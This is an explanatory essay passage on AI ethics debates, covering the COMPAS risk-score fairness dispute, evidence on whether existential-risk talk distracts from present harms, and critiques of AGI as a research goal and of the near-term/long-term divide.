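The company that developed COMPAS denied that it was biased. Its defence, outlined in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, relied partly on predictive parity, which means that the same risk rating corresponds to about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group:

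| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 36 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 40 | 70 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 12 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 52 | 61 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 24 (46%) | 12 (20%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk reoffend, so the program meets the developer's standard. But a person who will not reoffend has a 46% chance of a high-risk rating in Group A and a 20% chance in Group B. The gap arises because 48 people reoffend in Group A and only 39 in Group B. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot achieve predictive parity and also make both kinds of mistake equally often in each group. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour,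 part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing.

The company also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica replied that the racial gap in wrongly high scores became starker when it moved the cut-off as the company suggested. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a US courts journal, concluded that the journalists had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in the data that had put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting it made little difference to the rates of wrongly high and wrongly low scores. One commentator ProPublica quoted thought the scores might be unbiased from a sentencing judge's perspective but biased from a defendant's.

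Present harms are easier to study than future ones because investigators can compare a working system's decisions with what happened to real people, which nobody can do for superintelligence. But ProPublica measured errors in defendants' risk scores, not how much longer anyone spent in prison because of them, so it did not establish the size of the harm. Defendants can't easily find this out themselves. Calo cites a Wisconsin case in which the court let defendants challenge their scores but not the algorithm that produced them.

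### Four claims in one argument

Critics who call concern about future AI a distraction may be making any of four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Public attention is limited | People who hear about future dangers become less concerned about present ones |
| Money and talent go to the wrong problem | Funders or researchers leave work on present harms for work on future AI |
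| Lawmakers regulate the wrong thing | Bills on present harms stall while legislators work on hypothetical machines |
| Companies gain from talk of distant danger | Companies that give warnings attract investment or escape rules on their current products |

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the argument down in a similar way, asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it detracts from work on present harms. They judged the argument largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the three questions are useful to both camps.

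### Public concern about AI

The claim about public attention is the easiest to test by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

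Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines.

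| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
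| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

Only one result looks like distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This effect did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger. All other changes in ratings of immediate harm were upward, though most were too small to rule out chance. Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones when they rated which harms AI could cause and how likely those harms were.

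Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to biased algorithms or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi mention that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, and cite a study of British headlines. But this coverage would be a distraction from present harms only if it replaced reports about problems such as biased software, rather than reports unrelated to AI. In the University of Zurich's announcement of their study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

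A test of campaign messages on 1,063 people should also reassure presentists. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Some of them work for advocacy groups and were looking for messages that would move the public. If they are right, extinction does not compete strongly for public attention, and futurists who want popular support have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

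Experts' concerns are spread widely too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 areas of risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). No single risk dominated, although the five-year limit gave the experts little reason to choose a distant one.

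*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a recent review, says the experiments count against the simple claim that concern about future AI distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how that concern affects institutions, including funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

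### Money and talent

Crawford was right that warnings about superintelligence had attracted money. But to show that they had diverted it from work on present harms, she would have needed to know where it would otherwise have gone. Baum's account of futurist ethics suggests that many donors would have chosen between AI and other threats to civilisation, such as nuclear war. Without the warnings, they might have funded research on pandemics and still given nothing to research on software used in courts.

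Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding, and that Google searches about the subject have held steady or increased. This suggests that interest in present harms hasn't collapsed, but concern about future AI may still have drawn some money or attention away. Suppose funding for work on present harms rises from $10 million to $12 million, but would have risen to $15 million if nobody had worried about future AI. That concern would have cost the field $3 million even though its funding grew. Researchers would need to follow particular funders' decisions to detect such a loss.

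The same difficulty arises with talent. An article in The Conversation about the pause letter reported that most major technology firms had cut their responsible-AI teams, the staff who look for problems such as bias in a company's own products. The cuts set back work on present harms, but companies may have made them to save money or avoid criticism. They would support the distraction argument only if managers had moved the people or the budget to work on future AI.

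The AI industry probably draws more people away from studying present harms than futurism does. According to figures that Swoboda and colleagues quote, funding for generative AI grew to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. Calo warned in 2017 that a few firms held far more data than anyone else, which would give leading researchers even more reason to work for them. He expected this to steer AI towards the aims of profit-driven companies.

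### What lawmakers did

In 2016 the American government largely agreed with the critics. Crawford and Calo had helped organise the White House workshops on AI, and the official report that followed ranked superintelligence well below existing risks. When Calo worried in 2017 about policymakers being distracted, he was describing a possibility more than something that had already happened in Washington.

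His case would have been stronger by 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that politicians were discussing the existential risk of AI in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. That November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. While senators were considering how to regulate AI, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said that fear of future harms could distract from "the many things that we can do in the here and now".

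Swoboda and colleagues reply with examples from US policy. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits give global warming priority over habitat loss.

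These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while concern about future ones is loud. But they come from one country, and nobody knows how many more such bills would have passed if legislators had never discussed extinction. A better test would compare legislatures that spent different amounts of time on future AI, or trace what happened to individual bills on present harms.

Lawmakers can also write a rule that covers the wrong systems. Newsom objected that the vetoed bill focused on the largest models and left out smaller, specialised ones that might do as much harm. A law that applied only to the largest models would not cover COMPAS, for example, which calculates its scores from a questionnaire and criminal records. In this case, the White House was wrong to assume that the same policies would address both present harms and future risks. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues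 concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce a present harm but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### What companies gain

Critics have suggested several ways companies might benefit from talk of catastrophe. The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that it encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation, because countries race to develop something that sounds so powerful. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it lets companies look responsible while drawing attention away from the harm they do now. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* argues that regulation could also help leading companies, because the rules they proposed would be expensive to follow and so were likely to protect them from start-ups.

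Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that it also led to much of the concern about existential risk. They add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger, because exaggerating it invites regulation. They also mention a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company trying to profit from fear would have little reason to do that.

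A company could warn the public about distant dangers and still resist rules on what it sells today. Large American companies asked European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest rules, according to the essay on AI's three factions. Lobbying records and internal documents would be better evidence of a company's motives than its public statements, especially if they showed executives raising future risks to delay rules on current products.

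Companies can also use the presentists' argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative predictions. An executive who wants to avoid limits on more powerful models has an obvious reason to agree with Crawford. In July 2026, however, Fortune (2026) reported that staff at several rival AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which could one day restrict their employers' products. Their statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, so the staff gave up little by making it, and employees' motives may differ from their employers'.

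A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Locksmiths gain from fear of burglary, for example, but burglary is still a real risk. If companies benefit from talk of extinction, that is a reason to seek independent advice about the risk, but it does not show that the risk is small.

### The case for counting future people

The two concerns sometimes compete, and a funder or researcher has to choose between them. Many futurists would accept leaving present people somewhat worse off because so many future people are at stake. Baum traces this view to a principle of equality. If all human lives have equal value, arguably the lives of people not yet born count as much as ours, and there could be far more of them.

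Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. A medical project will certainly save 1,000 people now. An AI safety project will lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. About eight billion people are alive, so if we count only them, the safety project saves 800 lives on average:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800

Now suppose that another 100 billion people will live if humanity survives. The safety project then saves an average of 10,800 lives:

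108,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10,800

Counting future people changes the project to prevent extinction from slightly worse than the alternative to more than ten times better. But even a donor who cares only about people alive today has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill all of them.

Baum applied this reasoning to Crawford's concern about racial bias in risk scores, and acknowledged that it can seem harsh. Bias in the courts matters greatly to people today, but it may have little effect on the distant future compared with an AI that transforms civilisation. He found it ironic that the principle behind opposition to racial bias, that every person counts equally, could also lead someone to set racial bias aside. A futurist could add that caring less about people because of when they are born is no more justified than caring less about them because of their race.

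### How presentists can answer

One answer is that the calculation above depends on the figure of one in ten million, and nobody knows how to measure such a figure for a real project. If the true figure is one in ten billion, the safety project saves about 11 lives on average and the medical project is clearly better. The safety project could also do harm by accidentally speeding up a dangerous technology. Estimates of present harms can be wrong too, but investigators can check them, as they did with COMPAS.

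A presentist who answers in this way can agree that future people count equally. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed completely about how likely it was. Present harms may also last. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether AI's demand for data is changing what people expect of privacy. If so, present harms would affect future people too, though presentists would need evidence that a particular harm will persist.

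Another answer is that people have duties that don't depend on adding up benefits. A court that mistakenly treats a defendant as dangerous has wronged that person, and can't make up for it by doing more good elsewhere. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that the point of due process is accuracy, to prevent false accusations. Officials who know that a score is unreliable owe it to defendants to correct it or stop using it, however many people may live in the future.

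This is a strong argument about what courts, legislators and software companies should do. It applies less clearly to a researcher or donor who had no part in the harm and is deciding what to work on or fund. The argument also supports protecting future people, because a company that builds a machine that might kill people has duties to everyone it puts at risk, including those born later.

Crawford and Mitchell also raise a question of fairness, since people who seldom suffer from biased software can easily ask its victims to wait. This is a good reason to give those victims a say in setting priorities. But extinction would kill them too, and the question of fairness has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

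Presentists can also reject arguments that rest on a tiny probability of a vast loss, since the same reasoning would justify work on almost any imaginable disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their money by promising an absurdly large reward.

Futurists reply that the danger from AI isn't tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. People insure their houses against less likely disasters. When *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

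But 5% is the chance of the disaster, not the chance that a particular project will prevent it, which could still be one in ten million. Similarly, a single voter has almost no chance of deciding a national election, although voters together always decide it. If thousands of researchers could together reduce a 5% risk to 4%, the fact that each contributes little would be no reason to abandon the work. To reject the whole field, a presentist has to argue that 5% is far too high or that even thousands of researchers would make no difference.

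## Is general intelligence the wrong goal for AI research?

Some critics think researchers should not aim for AGI at all, even if it is coming soon and work on it takes nothing away from present problems. They argue that the concept is too vague to guide research, that engineers can't properly test a machine meant to do everything, and that companies and movements with interests of their own made the goal popular.

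### What would count as success

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argued that AGI makes a poor "north star", or guiding aim for the whole field. They named six problems that they thought talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague claims are hard to refute. Researchers may announce that a program has "imagination", for example, when they have shown only that it links objects with their usual surroundings.
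- **Presuming value-neutrality:** a definition of intelligence can look purely technical, but whoever writes it has decided which abilities are worth having.
- **Goal lottery:** researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money, whatever its merits.
- **Generality debt:** developers call a tool "general" and so put off deciding what it is for. Somebody has to make those decisions later, when they take more work.
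- **Normalized exclusion:** the people whom AGI would affect have little say in the goal, and neither do experts from other fields or researchers who can't afford huge amounts of computing power.

People can mean very different things by AGI. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead divides intelligence into ten abilities, scores each out of ten using tests of human abilities, and requires all 100 points for AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new information in long-term memory.

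If GPT-5 had been able to earn $100 billion, it would have been an AGI under the agreement, but it would still have been 43 points short of the score Hendrycks and colleagues require. A model with a perfect score that cost too much to run at a profit would have been an AGI only under their definition.

Experts also disagree about whether existing systems are generally intelligent. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers at American universities concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist. Part of their evidence, according to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, was a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a later model from the same company,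 57% on their measure of general intelligence.

One way to answer the charge of vagueness is to choose a definition and measure models against it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Their score shows how fast the models improved and what they still lacked. But it depends on choices that no experiment can settle. For instance, it gives speed the same weight as reasoning and leaves out physical skill, which would make little sense to someone who builds robots.

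The AI researcher François Chollet prefers to define AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, when his group released it in 2026. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had doubts about his earlier tests because the publicity around such tests encourages researchers to chase high scores for their own sake.

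Another answer is that a vague goal can still be useful. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they still make progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves think privacy benefits from being contested, because people can adapt the idea to new circumstances. They propose "the support and benefit of human beings" as the field's overarching goal, if it must have one. This is easier to defend as worthwhile than AGI, but it is at least as vague, and almost any researcher could claim to be working towards it.

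DeepMind's history suggests that a vague ambition and precise targets can work together. Shane Legg co-founded the company to build general intelligence, and its researchers then worked on problems with clear measures of success, including Atari games, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. This supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific about each project, but not their advice to drop the larger ambition, which may have helped DeepMind choose its projects and attract people.

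Some of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' examples also come from periods when few researchers were pursuing AGI. They illustrate the goal lottery with the long neglect of neural networks while the industry invested in expert systems, which were narrow. Researchers were competing for higher scores on narrow tests long before AGI became a popular aim. AGI may make these problems worse, but they don't measure how much.

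Their call for a variety of goals is more persuasive, because it would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition. They want computing power spread more evenly across aims and methods. If most of it goes to one approach and that approach fails, the field will have few alternatives ready. AI has managed with several goals before. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh quotes Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, in which the field's two central goals are to make computers more useful and to understand the principles that make intelligence possible. Neither goal requires a machine that can do everything a person can.

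### Testing a machine that can do anything

Roger Schank, an AI researcher known for his work on language, came to prefer specialised machines late in his career. In the 1970s and 1980s he always told reporters that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. He later admitted that this seemed a safe answer because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong. By 2008 he no longer expected such machines even in his grandson's lifetime, but he still thought people could build very intelligent machines. He wanted researchers to make "intelligent special purpose entities", each an expert in one field. His example was a machine for the shipping industry that would be a poor companion but would know about every shipping accident that had ever happened, and why.

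Schank's case rested on what was achievable and useful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the philosopher Émile Torres added an argument about safety in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers usually test a product under the conditions in which people are supposed to use it. Gebru and Torres pointed out that this is hard for something advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". They urged researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

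To see the difficulty, imagine a bank that wants a program to read the amounts on its own printed cheques, with fewer than one mistake in 1,000. The bank picks 3,000 cheques at random from its ordinary business, and the program reads them all correctly. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of such a perfect run would be only about 5%:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the program is good enough. It can also have a clerk deal with any cheque that isn't on the bank's printed form, so that the program is used only under the conditions in which it was tested.

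Now suppose the bank buys a general assistant that reads cheques, writes letters, explains tax rules and repairs software. It picks 3,000 requests at random from those its staff make, and the assistant again gets everything right. Its overall error rate is probably below one in 1,000. But perhaps one request in 10,000 is about the account of a customer who has died, and the assistant gets every one of these wrong. The chance that the test included no such request is about 74%:

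0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

To catch failures like this, the bank would have to test each kind of request separately. If there were 10,000 kinds and each needed 3,000 tests, it would have to run 30 million tests, and its staff would keep thinking of new things to ask.

Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, similarly described an "avalanche of tests" for real systems such as ChatGPT, as people kept inventing tasks instead of testing a model for one specialised task. Even a correct answer may reveal little about what a model can do in general. Haigh gave ChatGPT a well-known game-show puzzle in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should then switch to the remaining door. ChatGPT explained this perfectly. Haigh then wrote six versions in which switching would not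 help, changing only a word or two each time, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all six. In one of them, the host had opened a door to reveal the car. Newer models reason much better, but testers still need to change familiar questions to find out whether a model has merely learned the usual answer.

But the argument from testing has limits. If the bank uses the general assistant only to read cheques, it can test the assistant on the same 3,000 cheques as the narrow program. Testing becomes difficult when people can use a system for anything, and a customer can restrict its use even if the developer doesn't. Testing is harder for the developer, which sells the same model to millions of people without knowing what they will all do with it.

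A narrow purpose also doesn't guarantee a safe product. The program that recommended sending home pneumonia patients who had asthma had one clearly defined job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that organisations often use software to predict crime or choose employees without good evidence that it works. They could test these systems properly, but may not do so.

The most serious objection to Schank's advice is that general models have overtaken many specialised ones. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs built for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. Specialised programs have had major successes too, such as AlphaFold, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize. But a shipping company that wanted Schank's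 accident expert today would probably start with a general model and give it the accident records.

This success doesn't resolve Gebru and Torres's objection, because as a model becomes good at more things, people use it for more things and developers have more uses to test. The case for specialised systems is now strongest where a failure would be very damaging and the job is easy to define.

### What AI researchers think of the goal

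In 2009, an AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. AAAI (2025) surveyed a larger group, of 475 people, for a report on the future of AI research. Asked about priorities, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% favoured pursuing AGI directly. The survey also found that 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

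These answers don't amount to a rejection of AGI, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues might welcome them. A researcher who wanted both AGI and an acceptable balance of risks would have had to choose which to put first. The 76% doubted a method, and could still have wanted to reach AGI in some other way. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed stopping AGI research until people could fully control the results, and 82% wanted any AGI built by a private company to be under public control. Most respondents, then, seem to have been willing to let AGI research continue, but not to let its developers alone decide what to do with the result.

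The respondents may not be typical of the field, since 67% of them worked in universities and 53% were in North America. They also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, for example, so the figures on AGI may also come from a self-selected part of the sample. The respondents answered before the models of 2026 appeared.

If academics didn't put AGI first, someone else must have made it so prominent. The obvious candidates are the companies and investors that pay for the largest models. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds the American government, which it calls the "chief enabler" of the race to AGI under both Presidents Biden and Trump. It says the government has helped American companies by investing in them, using executive powers and choosing not to regulate.

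### The movements behind AGI

Gebru and Torres offer a different explanation, which is that a group of related movements made AGI attractive to the people with money. They call the group TESCREAL, after the movements' initials:

| Movement | What its members want or believe |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their abilities and live much longer |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become new kinds of minds |
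| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and make decisions better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In their view, the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid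 accountability. This summary of their argument follows Brennan's critical reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

Brennan agrees that the label can reveal assumptions that outsiders would otherwise miss. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, yet both think that AI will do a great deal to determine the future and that human minds are not unique. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance people or settle space. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might cause human extinction within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

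The goal also can't have come from these movements, because Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were predicting machines with human abilities around 1960, decades before effective altruism or longtermism had a name. Haigh describes AGI as a revival of that early dream. Gebru and Torres may still be right that the movements helped revive it and find money for it.

Even if the goal of building AGI has roots in eugenics, that wouldn't make it impossible or worthless. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists of every political view now use. But anyone can check the mathematics of correlation, whereas people choose a goal for reasons, and if the original reasons were bad, its supporters need to give better ones. People who want AGI to cure diseases have offered a better reason, and critics should judge it separately from the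 history.

### AI as a brand

Other critics focus less on philosophy and more on how AI is sold. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a linguist who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. They argue that promises of paradise and warnings of extinction contribute to the same hype, because both exaggerate what the technology can do. They recommend asking what a product automates and who benefits.

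Haigh connects this argument to the history of the name "AI". The computer industry usually invents new names to make familiar ideas sound exciting, but in the 2020s it gave an old name to new technology. Neural network specialists, who had long preferred the term "machine learning", suddenly began calling their work AI. He thinks they did so because everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and novels. He suggests that people would have responded to a warning that "large language models will kill us all" by asking how, whereas everybody has seen a film in which an artificial intelligence tries to do so.

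The name can mislead customers too. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side challenged them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too. Haigh thinks users like Schwartz expected the coldly accurate computer of science fiction. His complaint about the brand is persuasive here, because a more modest name might have led people to check the answers.

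But the way companies advertise a program doesn't show what it can do. Haigh called language models "engines of bullshit", and doubted that a technology so good at faking intelligence would be the best basis for the real thing. That judgement looks weaker now. As Briefly reports, the *Nature* commentary's list of achievements includes theorems that language models helped mathematicians to prove and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

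### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of debate. It explains why in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), which mainly objects to how people reason about those risks.

Loi and colleagues first criticize technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people decide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Loi and colleagues object that once people assume AGI is coming, they argue about how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it. They would prefer to treat AGI as one possible outcome, which governments could encourage or prevent through policy.

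This is a fair criticism of executives who present their own plans as inevitable, but it is less fair to many of the people who fear AGI. Yudkowsky could hardly campaign to stop AI research if he thought nothing could stop it. Loi and colleagues also quote the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author as predicting rapid progress, but that prediction was conditional on certain trends not slowing down, so the two were not calling the result inevitable.

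Loi and colleagues also object to what they call false precision. A gambler can find the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but nobody can observe how often AGI leads to disaster. Expert surveys collect personal judgements, which can look like measurements once they are put into a formula. They think such formulas also favour harms that are easy to count. A philosopher can multiply a small chance of extinction by trillions of future lives, but can't calculate the value of a person's dignity or rights in the same way. The method may therefore look neutral while giving one kind of ethics an advantage.

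Their alternative starts with the rights of people affected by existing systems. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing a system's effects on those rights and investigates how people use AI in particular places. When it studied chatbots before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it found that safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. An investigator can find such a fault in a general-purpose model without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

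Loi and colleagues think this work also matters for the distant future. They describe a chain of events in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with a threat to its existence. They call this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as an AI with the wrong goals, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. However, they offer no way to compare the likelihood of the two, so their claim has the same weakness they find in forecasts about AGI.

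## Do the two camps really disagree, and can they work together?

Presentists and futurists do disagree, but "near-term" and "long-term" are poor words for what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people use the two terms for several different things, sometimes within one definition. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today. But he defined long-term issues by the kind of AI that would cause them. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

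- **Capabilities:** whether the issue comes from existing AI or from something much more advanced.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or reach far into the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the issue.
- **Extremity:** how large the effects could be.

Each dimension is a scale with many positions between the ends. Here are rough positions for three issues:

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
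|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased risk scores in courts | Existing, narrow | Mostly immediate | High | Serious for defendants, limited for humanity |
| Mass surveillance that becomes permanent | Existing or slightly better | Could last for generations | High for the surveillance, low for its permanence | Very large |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | More advanced than today's | Could be permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |

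Risk scores are clearly a presentist concern and loss of control a futurist one, but permanent surveillance doesn't fit neatly into either camp. A government can watch its citizens with existing software, and if it used that software to stop any opposition from forming, it might stay in power for generations. A futurist who looked only at advanced AI would miss this danger, and so would a presentist who looked only at immediate effects. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives a similar example, in which biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies together lock in extreme global inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone chose to work mainly on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI because they thought other researchers had neglected these effects.

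The four dimensions also help show where the two camps disagree. The best-understood problems are seldom the most extreme, so researchers usually have to accept less certainty to work on a larger danger. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tradeoff may be a central cause of the divide. How someone resolves it depends partly on values, such as whether we owe more to people alive now or to those worst off. It also depends on beliefs about how fast AI will improve and whether early work can help.

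But if most research falls at one end or the other of all four scales, "two camps" is still a fair summary. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed a few research groups on a chart by their own judgement and did not count how many projects fell in between.

### Baum's new dividing line

Baum wanted to replace the two camps with "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. Kate Crawford and Nick Bostrom would both be societalists, since they care about what AI does to people. The intellectualists would include programmers who only want their systems to score better on tests as well as those who dream of building a mind. Baum argued for societalism and proposed three projects that he thought would help with both near-term and long-term AI.

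The first is to make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's job. Baum expected such a norm to last, as norms against slavery and racism have. Researchers who now worry about the safety of medical software would worry about human-level AI once it was close. Some would also start thinking about ethics more generally and come to care about future generations, which is how many people became futurists.

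Another project is technical research on problems that simple and advanced systems share. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists several. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, said that the distinction between near and long term was unnecessary for these problems, and that people from both camps had praised the paper.

Baum's third project is policy. Lawyers who work on today's AI have to learn how it works, and governments that regulate it have to hire people who know. That knowledge and those staff would be useful later. Legislators could also write laws in general terms, such as a duty to choose "the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that the laws would still apply as the technology changes.

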